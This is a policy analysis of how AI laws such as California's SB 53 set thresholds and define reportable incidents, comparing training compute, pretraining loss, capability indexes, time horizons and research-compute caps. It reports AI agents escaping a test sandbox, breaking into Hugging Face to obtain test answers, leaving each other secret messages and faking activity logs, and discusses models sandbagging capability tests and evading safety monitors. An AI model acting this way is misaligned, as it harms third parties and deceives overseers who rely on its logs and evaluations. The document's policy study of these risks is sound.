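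Companies can also change the rules. Anthropic dropped its earlier promise to pause, and OpenAI reserves the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, as long as OpenAI says so publicly and keeps its own protection stronger. Companies can use the same discretion to be more cautious, though they can end a voluntary pause whenever they choose. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models at the end of November so that safety measures could keep up.

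Outside evaluators could reduce this problem. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, four organisations began working inside the company in November 2026 to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Anthropic thinks third parties should eventually decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether it is good enough. Both arrangements need experts with deep access to the models, and there may not be enough such experts.

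The clearest advantage of a compute threshold is that it takes little work to apply, while a thorough capability test can take an enormous amount. In the novice trial, 153 people attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, about 22,600 hours altogether. The trial produced an uncertain estimate for one kind of user and one kind of danger. Automated tests take much less work, but in biology they have the weakest connection to harm.

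Capability triggers also miss dangers that a company hasn't thought of, because it can't write tests for them. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI's framework applies only to specific dangers that the company can name and measure. A compute threshold can bring a very large model under scrutiny even when nobody yet knows what dangers to look for.

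## Why did California's law not require a report of the Hugging Face intrusion?

OpenAI probably had no duty to report the July 2026 intrusion because SB 53 covers only a narrow set of incidents. Three of the law's four categories require serious harm, and the fourth requires both deception and increased risk, a combination that is hard to establish. The models might also fall below the law's compute threshold and so be exempt, but outsiders can't check this because OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used to train them.

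During an internal hacking test, GPT-5.6 Sol and the unreleased OpenAI model gained internet access that OpenAI had meant to deny them and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) says that they were looking for the test's answers, and that the unreleased model was a research prototype it has since deactivated. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible.

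### What the law counts as an incident

SB 53 requires frontier developers to tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent threat, the developer must tell law enforcement within 24 hours, according to an analysis by the California Assembly.

California's law requires a report only if an event fits one of four categories, all of which concern covered models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations. An incident caused by a model below that threshold would not be reportable even if it killed people.

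| Category | The July intrusion |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury | No known injury |
| A catastrophic risk results in actual harm | No known harm on the scale that the law calls catastrophic |
| The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury | Arguably a loss of control, but no known injury |
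| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Uncertain |

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied these categories to the facts known in July and concluded that the intrusion did not meet the first three, because each requires actual harm. The loss-of-control category sounds closest to what happened, but it requires that someone be physically hurt, no matter how many companies a model breaks into. SB 53 treats an autonomous cyberattack as a possible source of catastrophe, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

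### The deception category

The fourth category doesn't require harm, but an event must meet all of its several conditions. Arnold and Llerena thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, since they had bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. Another reading is that the models had simply used every available means of solving the task. In July, the public did not know whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing.

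In late August, two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reported more evidence about the models' behaviour. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, they found that the AI agents had left each other secret messages on a message board and faked parts of their activity logs. Around 1,200 agents found the board, and 700 joined the attack. Faking a log fairly clearly deceives whoever relies on it, so the law's deception condition now looks easier to meet than it did in July. OpenAI could still dispute the purpose of the faked logs, because the law covers only deception that subverts the developer's controls or monitoring.

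People also disagree about the exception for evaluations. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, and the wording supports them. The exception applies to evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, and apparently did not expect an attack on a real company.

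Arnold and Llerena considered the last condition, a material increase in catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy. The intrusion caused limited financial harm and no physical injury, far short of mass casualties. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities could also increase the risk somewhat, so it is hard to say how large an increase is "material".

One could reasonably argue that the intrusion was reportable despite the small amount of damage, because the condition concerns what an event reveals about risk. OpenAI itself called the intrusion unprecedented and said it implied that hacking abilities seen in tests also work in real-world settings. A regulator could treat that as evidence of increased risk, but a company could equally conclude in good faith that it had nothing to report.

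### Was it the incident definition or the compute line?

California officials have said that the intrusion didn't have to be reported, but they haven't fully explained why. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold". He could have meant the law's definition of an incident or its training-compute threshold. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which suggests that the office meant the definition. Snow spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings about the faked logs.

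Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan also said at the hearing that it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies had met the law's "thresholds" when the legislature passed it. It is unclear which thresholds she meant. Mission Local interprets the word as the level of threat that would require a report. If she meant training compute, her remark conflicts with Kumar and Manning's count of two models above 10^26 FLOP in April 2025, five months before SB 53 became law.

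Anthropic's Sam McCandlish supports the compute explanation. He says California's review attributes the lack of a reporting requirement to the law's reliance on the 10^26 training-compute threshold. The state's Government Operations Agency published that review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in November, and the governor's office summarised it in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The summary says the state should set baseline standards for "all AI companies". None of its headline recommendations mentions 10^26 or proposes another compute figure.

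A law covering every AI company would depend much less on a compute threshold, so the recommendation is compatible with McCandlish's account. But the state could have other reasons for wanting broader coverage, and the same summary recommends expanding incident reporting, which would be necessary even if both models were far above the threshold.

The evidence therefore favours Arnold and Llerena's explanation. Lowering the compute threshold would not have made the intrusion reportable under any of the three categories that require harm. The threshold matters only if the intrusion met every condition of the deception category. In that case, OpenAI would have had to report it only if at least one model involved was trained with more than 10^26 operations.

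OpenAI's account gives no training-compute figure for GPT-5.6 Sol or the prototype. EconoTimes reported David Sacks's estimate of about 10^27 operations for leading models, which would suggest that both were above the law's threshold. But Anthropic's disclosures showed how unreliable such estimates can be. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 earlier in the year, the company said it had complied. That suggests OpenAI accepts that the law applies to it, but doesn't show that either model was above the threshold.

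### Reporting before anyone is hurt

SB 53's incident categories concern what a model has done or caused, which is much more directly related to danger than the amount of compute used to train it. But the law could still miss a real cyberattack because it requires proof of injury, catastrophic damage or deception. Under driving law, by contrast, police can arrest a drunk driver who hasn't hit anyone, and prosecutors don't have to prove that the driver meant to put people at risk.

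A report only screens events and doesn't lead directly to punishment, so the definition should be less demanding. It should miss few serious events, even if many of the reported events turn out to be minor.

Arnold and Llerena point out that the existing definition is also circular. Officials often need more information to decide whether a model deceived its developer or whether an event shows increased risk, and incident reports are supposed to provide that information. Under SB 53, the company has to answer these questions before it knows whether it must report, and it has an interest in deciding that it doesn't.

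Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of events likely to change what the government or public understands about AI risks, including unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in areas such as biology and hacking, and security failures. These reports could be brief, with more demanding disclosures required only for a narrower set of events. The Hugging Face intrusion would qualify, whatever the models were trying to do.

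A broader rule might also lead some companies to do fewer or less thorough risk assessments, if they had to report only what those assessments found. Arnold and Llerena would reduce this incentive by setting minimum requirements for the assessments and letting companies combine and anonymise some reports. They also suggest regular reports on unreleased models, so that companies don't have to write a full report while dealing with an emergency.

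OpenAI announced the intrusion well within 15 days of discovering its models' role, even though the law did not require a report. A report under SB 53 might not have added much, since the law requires little more than the date and a short summary. The greater concern is that a company could choose to stay silent. Mission Local reports that SB 53 also did not cover unauthorised access by Anthropic and Meta models, which was disclosed later, or an earlier incident in May in which agents hijacked a German website. Reuters linked the May incident to OpenAI.

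Voluntary disclosure also lets the company decide what outsiders can investigate. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood's investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. The public therefore learned much more about the models' behaviour than about whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

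The same gap exists outside California. Arnold and Llerena say that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define critical safety incidents the same way California's law does. An event like this one could fall outside the reporting requirements of all three laws.

### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion if Governor Newsom had signed it, because there were several ways to trigger it. The vetoed bill defined a safety incident more broadly than the law does. Its definition included a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI would not have needed to find deception or physical injury for the incident to count, though it could still have disputed the increase in risk.

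Wiener's claim also depends on the models' undisclosed training compute. SB 1047 had the same compute threshold as SB 53, so it wouldn't have covered the models if they were below it. Its ban on using models that posed an unreasonable risk might not have applied either, because the bill exempted use exclusively for training or "reasonable evaluation", and OpenAI was evaluating the models when they escaped. A prosecutor could have argued that the evaluation wasn't reasonable.

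The better argument for SB 1047 is that, unlike SB 53, it would have required annual independent audits from January 2026. An auditor might have found weaknesses in OpenAI's testing arrangements before July, whether or not the later intrusion counted as an incident. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have let the state start work on mandatory audits and made companies do more to prevent a loss of control.

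### How OpenAI and California responded

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had supported only after Newsom signed it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. It proposed defining these incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

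OpenAI's proposed definition doesn't require deception, and the word "could" would allow the law to apply before anyone had suffered harm. The definition fits the Hugging Face intrusion well but would exclude some other containment failures. For example, KQED describes a separate OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and posted to the software site GitHub. The definition would not cover that escape unless the model also threatened another organisation's confidential data.

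Some people suspected that OpenAI was also protecting its business. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, warned that expensive monitoring could create a "moat" around established developers. A year earlier, OpenAI had argued that small companies couldn't absorb the cost of rules meant for large ones. Like Sacks's objection to a federal threshold, the concern is fairly weak if the duties apply only to large developers, but it would be much stronger if California extended them to every AI company.

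Newsom's office defended SB 53, telling Mission Local that the state had designed it "to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends the law more fully, arguing that SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence that governments can check and use to write better laws. On that view, the law is an early step that can reasonably be revised as people learn more. But information about the intrusion is the kind of evidence such a law should collect, and *Trust but Verify* accepts that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

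In September Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare stronger rules. *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) cites AI agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat companies' security protocols. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed, including the idea of a "kill switch" for dangerous models.

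This order led to the November review, which recommends independent testing throughout training, development and release, as well as baseline standards and expanded incident reporting. Companies would need verified ways to contain and shut down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Independent testing during training would be especially relevant to the Hugging Face case, because one of the models was a prototype that OpenAI never planned to release.

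These are recommendations, so SB 53's definition of an incident remains in force until the legislature changes it. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

Attorney General Rob Bonta, who is investigating the intrusion, introduced a bill with state senator Josh Becker in December. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) says the bill would require independent verification of monthly safety reports from the five fastest-moving AI companies. A company that reports every month doesn't have to decide whether an event was serious enough to report, though the state would still need to specify what the reports must include.

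## Would another measurable quantity serve better than training compute?

No single alternative is clearly better. A company's revenue is easy to check but only loosely related to what its models can do. Scores on capability tests are much more closely related, but they aren't available until a model exists, and the tests go out of date. Two newer measures attracted attention in late 2026, when AI companies and California officials were looking for ways to slow AI development. One is how well a model predicts text, and the other is how much of a company's computing power goes into AI research. Each measures something that training compute doesn't, but neither is much use without auditors inside the company.

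### Revenue, training cost and research spending

Existing laws and proposals mostly use a company's finances to narrow a compute threshold. A legislature could instead drop the compute threshold and regulate every model developed by a sufficiently large company.

The argument for a company-based rule is that much of the danger depends on the company as a whole. How well OpenAI isolates its test environments affects every model it tests, including the unreleased prototype that helped break into Hugging Face. A company-based rule also avoids disputes over how to calculate a single model's total, such as whether to count synthetic data or the compute behind a teacher model. It would still apply to Anthropic, even though most of the Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. It would also be harder to avoid, because splitting up a company is harder than splitting its work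 among smaller training runs.

Revenue is the easiest of these figures to check, because companies already report it to tax authorities and often to investors. But a laboratory can raise billions of dollars and make a dangerous discovery long before it sells anything, if it ever does. Large technology companies would also have to decide how much of their revenue comes from AI, because Anthropic's federal proposal counts only that part. If a search engine uses a language model to answer some queries, accountants could defend very different figures for AI's share of the advertising income.

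Training cost is closer to the model, but it is training compute multiplied by a price, so it has all of compute's weaknesses and also changes with market prices. Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and averages 40% of that speed. A run of just over 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours. It would cost $139 million at $2 an hour and $97 million at $1.40 an hour. SB 1047 applied only above $100 million, so a 30% fall in prices would have taken this model outside the bill.

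Research spending probably tracks capability best of the three. It includes salaries, experiments and failed training runs, all of which help a company make better models, and it would cover a laboratory with no revenue. But companies have some choice about what to call research, and they could pay another firm to do part of it. Anthropic's proposal uses research spending as an alternative to revenue, so a company is covered if it exceeds either threshold.

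The main objection to all three is that they miss small and foreign developers. A small biology company could train a model like ESM3 and stay far below $500 million in revenue. A company's size is a better guide to whether it can afford safety testing than to whether its models need it. A Chinese developer might publish a powerful model for anyone to download, earn nothing from it in the United States and file no accounts there.

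### OpenAI's proposal for a loss limit

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. To measure it, a developer gives the model a text that it did not see in training. At each step, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next, and the loss is an average over all the tokens:

loss = average of −ln(probability of the actual next token)

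Pachocki's essay uses the term perplexity, which is e^loss. If a model always gave the right token a probability of one half, its loss would be 0.69 and its perplexity 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely options.

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI has tracked this figure privately since at least 2019. For models from GPT-3.5 onwards, the test text is some of the company's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems when it reached about 0.76. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be, according to a passage quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026).

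Companies would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. One possible milestone is a replacement for today's chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of trouble in a model's written reasoning. Such a limit would be much stricter than the compute thresholds in existing laws, because a developer that reached it would have to stop until it met the milestone. Mistakes in the measure would therefore matter more.

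One large advantage of loss over compute is that it falls when a developer finds a better algorithm or cleans up its data. If a company learned to reach a loss of 0.76 with a tenth of the operations, a loss limit would still catch the model, while a compute threshold might miss it. Tenobrus of METR, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), makes this argument because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

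It is hard to know where to set the limit, though. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the change of pace is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that its test text is small.

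### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve. He praised loss as a research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but listed three drawbacks of using it as a limit.

The most serious problem is that loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. In the figures given earlier, o3 was far more capable than GPT-4o at almost the same loss, and it also outscored GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit set a little below GPT-4's loss would therefore have permitted most of the progress OpenAI made in that time, including reasoning models.

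Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A very low loss is good evidence that a model is capable, but a model with a higher loss may still be capable. A loss limit would therefore be a poor filter, because it would miss many capable models, though it would raise few false alarms about general ability.

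Kaplan's second drawback is that a developer can change the number without changing the model much. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists training setup and test format among the things that affect it. Even honest companies get different results because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,200. If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their average losses per token are 0.92 and 0.71. The second model would appear almost at Pachocki's next window, though it is no better than the first. Davidmanheim raised this problem because Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. OpenAI staff answered that it is easy to correct, which seems right, since one can divide the total loss by the number of characters instead.

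Deliberate manipulation is harder to deal with. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would assign a probability of zero to any token containing that letter, so its loss on ordinary text would be infinite. An auditor would notice that at once, but a company could raise the loss more subtly. If a model gave a probability of 10^−20 to one token in every thousand, its average loss would rise by about 0.046. That is more than the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and about two years of OpenAI's progress at the pre-2026 rate.

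Auditors could look for such tricks by reading the training code and data, or by training the model a little further to see whether its loss suddenly improves. Some cases would still be ambiguous. For example, a company might have good reasons to train its models to predict several tokens at once, which could worsen their loss on ordinary next-token prediction. Davidmanheim still thinks pretraining loss is harder to game than most other plausible measures.

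The third drawback is that companies would have an incentive, as described earlier, to put heavier reinforcement learning on top of smaller base models. The Rupture Brief quotes Kaplan's warning that this "may be a more dangerous path". Lorica adds another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could spend a pause finding better ways to train. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year. If that continued while a company waited at the limit for a year, then when the limit rose the company could train a model about 0.3 units better on Ho and colleagues' scale with no extra compute. That is more than six months of ordinary progress in one step, and anyone who had stolen the company's methods in the meantime could do the same.

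Larsen and colleagues call this build-up an overhang. They reply that an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the later jump does more harm than the delay did good, and that almost every way of slowing AI creates one. They would adopt a loss limit, preferably along with limits on algorithmic research. However, they think current base models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, the outcome they fear most. If so, a loss limit adopted now would come too late to prevent it.

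According to Faisal, Kaplan would keep sharing loss data but add three measures: a capability score for the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would verify the results. The additions would fill the largest gap in Pachocki's proposal, which allowed for "other measurements" but did not specify them. They would also bring back the difficulties of capability testing, and there is no agreed way to estimate AI's effect on research speed.

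Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily make the companies' losses comparable by preparing one test text for everybody. The third party would have to keep the text secret, because a model that had trained on it would score too well. The choice of text would also matter, because a loss measured on computer code, as OpenAI's is, may reveal little about how much a model knows about viruses.

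### Capability indexes

A composite index measures finished models, so its score includes the effects of reinforcement learning. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the S-shaped formula from Ho and colleagues to combine many benchmarks into one score. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the method works even when each model has been tested on only some of the benchmarks.

In a small example, the steepness in the formula is 1 and the difficulty of test X is 0. Model A scores 73% on test X, which gives it a capability of 1. It scores 27% on test Y, so test Y has a difficulty of 2. Model B has taken only test Y and scores 73%, so its capability is 3. The two models are now on one scale, although model B never took test X. The real index covers many models and tests at once and uses the values that best fit all the results.

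An index is closer than compute or loss to what a regulator cares about, but it still measures general ability, so it would miss dangerous specialised models such as those trained on DNA. A regulator would need tests for the particular danger to find them.

Writing a test score into law is difficult because a test becomes less useful as models improve. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. By 2025 GPT-4.1 had reached 90.2%, close to the practical maximum of about 93%, because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A legal threshold of 85% would have covered many ordinary models within a few years, even if it might have seemed in 2020 to cover only extraordinary ones. The test could then no longer have distinguished those ordinary models from better ones.

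An index can replace outdated tests, but doing so can change what its scores mean. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine tests in the company's current index and 14 that it has retired, some of them older versions of tests it still uses. A legal limit of 80 milligrams of alcohol means the same now as it did in 1967, but a score of 150 on an AI index could mean something different after the next revision. A law could partly avoid this problem by covering any model at least as capable as a named one, such as o3. Testers would then need to keep o3 available and agree on how to compare new models with it.

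Regulators would also have to decide whose index to use. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's internal version draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. Its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's public ones, so an outsider can't use the public index to check them. A government could run its own index and keep some of the tests secret, making them harder for companies to prepare for. But a company that wanted a low score could still train its model to underperform, or make little effort to elicit its full capabilities.

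### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon expresses capability in hours of human work. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, has a model try the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × log2(horizon / task length)))

The horizon is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, and k sets how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of 8 hours and a k of 0.7 would succeed at about 80% of two-hour tasks and 10% of 70-hour tasks.

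A law would therefore have to specify a success rate as well as a number of hours. A business that wants reliable work might care about the two-hour figure. An attacker who can try again after each failure might accept a 10% success rate, at which the same model has a horizon of 70 hours.

The time horizon is the candidate most directly related to one danger, that an AI system could carry out long projects without supervision. It might have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, when OpenAI had no definitive test of long-range autonomy. But the 2025 forum post *anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* objects that METR's longer tasks tend to need more specialised knowledge and harder problem-solving. A model might fail them because it lacks the knowledge, even if it could keep working for days on something easier. The post is right that one number can't separate these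 causes, and a rule about autonomy would need tests that can distinguish them.

Measurements in hours are also somewhat less precise than they seem. People work at different speeds, and someone who already knows a piece of software may finish in a tenth of the time a newcomer needs. As models improve, testers have to find longer tasks. Timing one person on a 200-hour task takes five working weeks, and a fair estimate needs several people and many tasks, so a regulator could easily end up with the least reliable measurements for the most capable models.

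### Capping research compute

Another approach is to regulate what a company does with all its chips. This targets the speed of AI progress, especially the possibility that AI systems will improve their successors faster than people can check them. The measure covers experiments as well as large training runs, so a company couldn't avoid it by training more efficiently.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how it might work. Each company would log every job that runs on its chips, including who started it, how long it ran and what code and data it used. It would convert the time into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. A mix of AI systems and people would then classify each job by whether it helped make models more capable. Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the totals and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects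 from the "non-capabilities" category, and an outside auditor would verify them.

In one example, an unrestricted company puts 66% of its compute into making models more capable. Under a pacing agreement, it puts 20% into that work and 51% into serving customers. The company could still sell its existing models, so restricting research this way would cost less than shutting down the chips.

Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They claim that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even if companies did try to cheat. If this means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 20% of its compute for research might be using 26%, which is 30% more than it reported. That might be tolerable for a cap meant to cut research by two-thirds, but the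 6% is an estimate for a system no one has yet run.

They worry most that a company could do research on chips outside the accounting system, or label capabilities research as something else. They admit that capabilities research has no crisp definition. Work on making a model follow instructions, for example, may make it both safer and more useful. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest requiring a company to spend perhaps 70% of its compute on outside customers and 25% on safety work, and to publish all the code and results from the safety work, with limited exceptions. Auditors then wouldn't have to decide what counted as safety research, because a company would hardly want to give its best capabilities research to competitors.

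Even a perfectly accurate share takes no account of a company's size. Under a 20% cap, a company with two million chips could use 400,000 of them for research, which is more than the 330,000 that a company with half a million chips and no cap would use if it devoted 66% to research. The cap also weakens as companies buy more chips. If a company cut its research share from 66% to 20% while its total compute grew about fourfold a year, as Kumar and Manning assume for the industry, its research compute would return to the old level within about ten months.

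California may be the first place to try such a cap. Focal News reports that Becker and Bonta's December bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would limit the share of computing power that leading companies can use for recursive self-improvement. The companies would report each month how much compute went to safety and how much to advancing capabilities. They would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train others. The state's Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter, so it could tighten the cap as companies added chips.

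Becker did not name the five fastest-moving companies that the bill would cover, and ranking companies by speed requires its own measure. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes the wider legislative package as establishing a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, which would be much stricter than a cap. Either policy would depend heavily on how self-improvement is defined, since people and AI systems often work on the same research project.

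The waiting period is simpler to check than the cap, because an auditor only needs to know when a model finished training and when researchers began to use it. Lifland and colleagues suggest nine months. Faisal reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a similar delay, measured in days. A delay would give people time to study a model before it helped to build the next one, though it wouldn't make any model less capable.

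### How the candidates compare

No candidate does well on all four tests below, because the measures available before training describe what goes into a model, while those closest to capability describe the model that results. Loss comes closest to doing well on all four, because it measures the result of training and developers can forecast it from small training runs, but reinforcement learning has made it a much worse guide to the finished model.

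| Quantity | Available before training? | Checkable by outsiders? | Close to capability? | Hard to manipulate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, as an estimate | Partly, from cloud companies' records | Fairly close for models built with similar methods | Moderately; distillation and inference compute offer ways round it |
| Company revenue | Yes | Yes, where the company files accounts | No | Fairly, apart from disputes over what counts as AI revenue |
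| Training cost | Yes, as an estimate | Partly | Less close than compute, because prices change | Moderately |
| Research spending | Yes | Yes, with an audit | Loosely | No, because companies have some choice about what to call research |
| Pretraining loss | As a forecast | Only with access to the model and a shared test text | Close for base models, poor after reinforcement learning | Only if auditors can inspect the training |
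| Capability index | No | Only with access to the model | Close for general ability, less so for specific dangers | Only if testers can detect deliberate underperformance |
| Time horizon | No | Only with access to the model and costly human timings | Close for long software tasks | Only if testers can detect deliberate underperformance |
| Share of compute spent on AI research | Yes | Only with access to the company's logs | No; it affects the speed of future progress | Only with intensive auditing |

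## How can a threshold and a direct test be combined?

No single quantity is enough, so lawmakers usually combine a threshold with a test. They can use the two in sequence, with a quick measurement to select cases for examination and a slower test to decide what happens to them. This reduces false alarms, but either stage can miss a dangerous case. A law can also make either one sufficient on its own, so that a driver who is under every drug limit can still be guilty of driving while impaired. This catches more dangerous cases but raises more false alarms. Drug-driving laws use both arrangements, while AI laws mostly use the sequence and leave the developer to run the test and judge the result.

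### Saliva, then blood

In England and Wales, a positive saliva test allows the police to have a health professional take blood, and the laboratory result decides whether the driver was over a limit. Risk Solutions' *Evaluation of the new drug driving legislation, one year after its introduction* (2017) traced these steps in records from more than 20 police forces. Of 4,292 saliva tests, 54% were positive for cannabis, cocaine or both. Police charged 61% of the drivers who tested positive with exceeding a drug limit, and nearly 10% with driving while impaired or refusing to give blood. The other 30% faced no further action.

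Among drivers whose saliva was positive for cannabis, the blood test cleared 30%, who had a THC level at or below the limit of 2 ng/mL. Some of them may have been over it while driving, because THC falls quickly and about one blood sample in five came at least two hours after the saliva test. Laboratories also subtract a margin for measurement error. In about one case in eight, nobody took blood, most often because the driver had poor veins or another medical problem.

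These difficulties have led the British government to consider dropping the blood test. Autocar reported in January 2026 that ministers were considering changing how police collect evidence, because officers sometimes can't get a blood sample and laboratories have backlogs. Peters (2025), a lawyer at the defence firm Olliers, had already objected to relying on saliva tests because they don't prove that a driver is over the limit. The evaluation supports this objection, at least for cannabis. If a positive saliva test had been enough for a conviction, about three in ten of the cannabis users could have lost their licences despite a blood result within the limit.

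The blood test can correct a faulty saliva result, but it is still only a more accurate measurement of the same proxy.

### Limits and impairment offences side by side

Britain introduced its drug limits because impairment was hard to prove. Prosecutors had to show both that the driver was impaired and that drugs were the cause, and from 2012 they succeeded in about 80% of cases. In 2015, the first year of the limits, 98% of prosecutions for exceeding one ended in a conviction. That figure was probably too high, because many contested cases, which take longer, had not yet come to trial. The AA's *Drivers in court 2024* (2025) found 11.5% fewer drug-driving convictions than prosecutions in 2024, which suggests a rate nearer 88%.

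At first, prosecutions under the limits came on top of those for the older impairment offence, which stayed at about their 2014 level. Convictions for exceeding a limit rose from 4,924 in 2016 to 19,709 in 2024, according to the Department for Transport's *Proposed changes to penalities for motoring offences* (2026). The AA's total for 2024 is 26,924, so the two counts must cover different things.

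Canada has both kinds of offence too, but its police have relied mainly on impairment. Since 2018 it has been an offence there to have 5 ng/mL of THC in the blood within two hours of driving, with a lesser offence from 2 ng/mL and a lower limit for people who have also been drinking. Perreault, in *Impaired driving in Canada, 2019*, shows how rarely police used the new limits at first:

| Charge | Drivers accused over drugs | Drivers accused over alcohol |
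|---|---|---|
| Impairment | 67% | 68% |
| Exceeding the limit for that substance | 17% | 75% |

Police can charge a driver with both exceeding a drug limit and driving while impaired. Canadian officers may demand a breath sample from any driver, but they need reasonable suspicion to demand saliva. After a positive saliva test, they can use a drug recognition examination instead of a blood test. According to Public Safety Canada's *Annual National Data Report to Inform Trends and Patterns in Drug-Impaired Driving* (2024), police used saliva kits 1,859 times in Saskatchewan in 2023 but only 43 times in Ontario, which has far more people. Some provinces have been reluctant to use the kits because they detect only cannabis and cocaine.

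Canadian courts found the driver guilty in 64% of drug cases between 2010 and 2019, compared with 82% of alcohol cases. Nearly all those drug cases came before Canada set drug limits, so they mostly show how hard it is to prove impairment.

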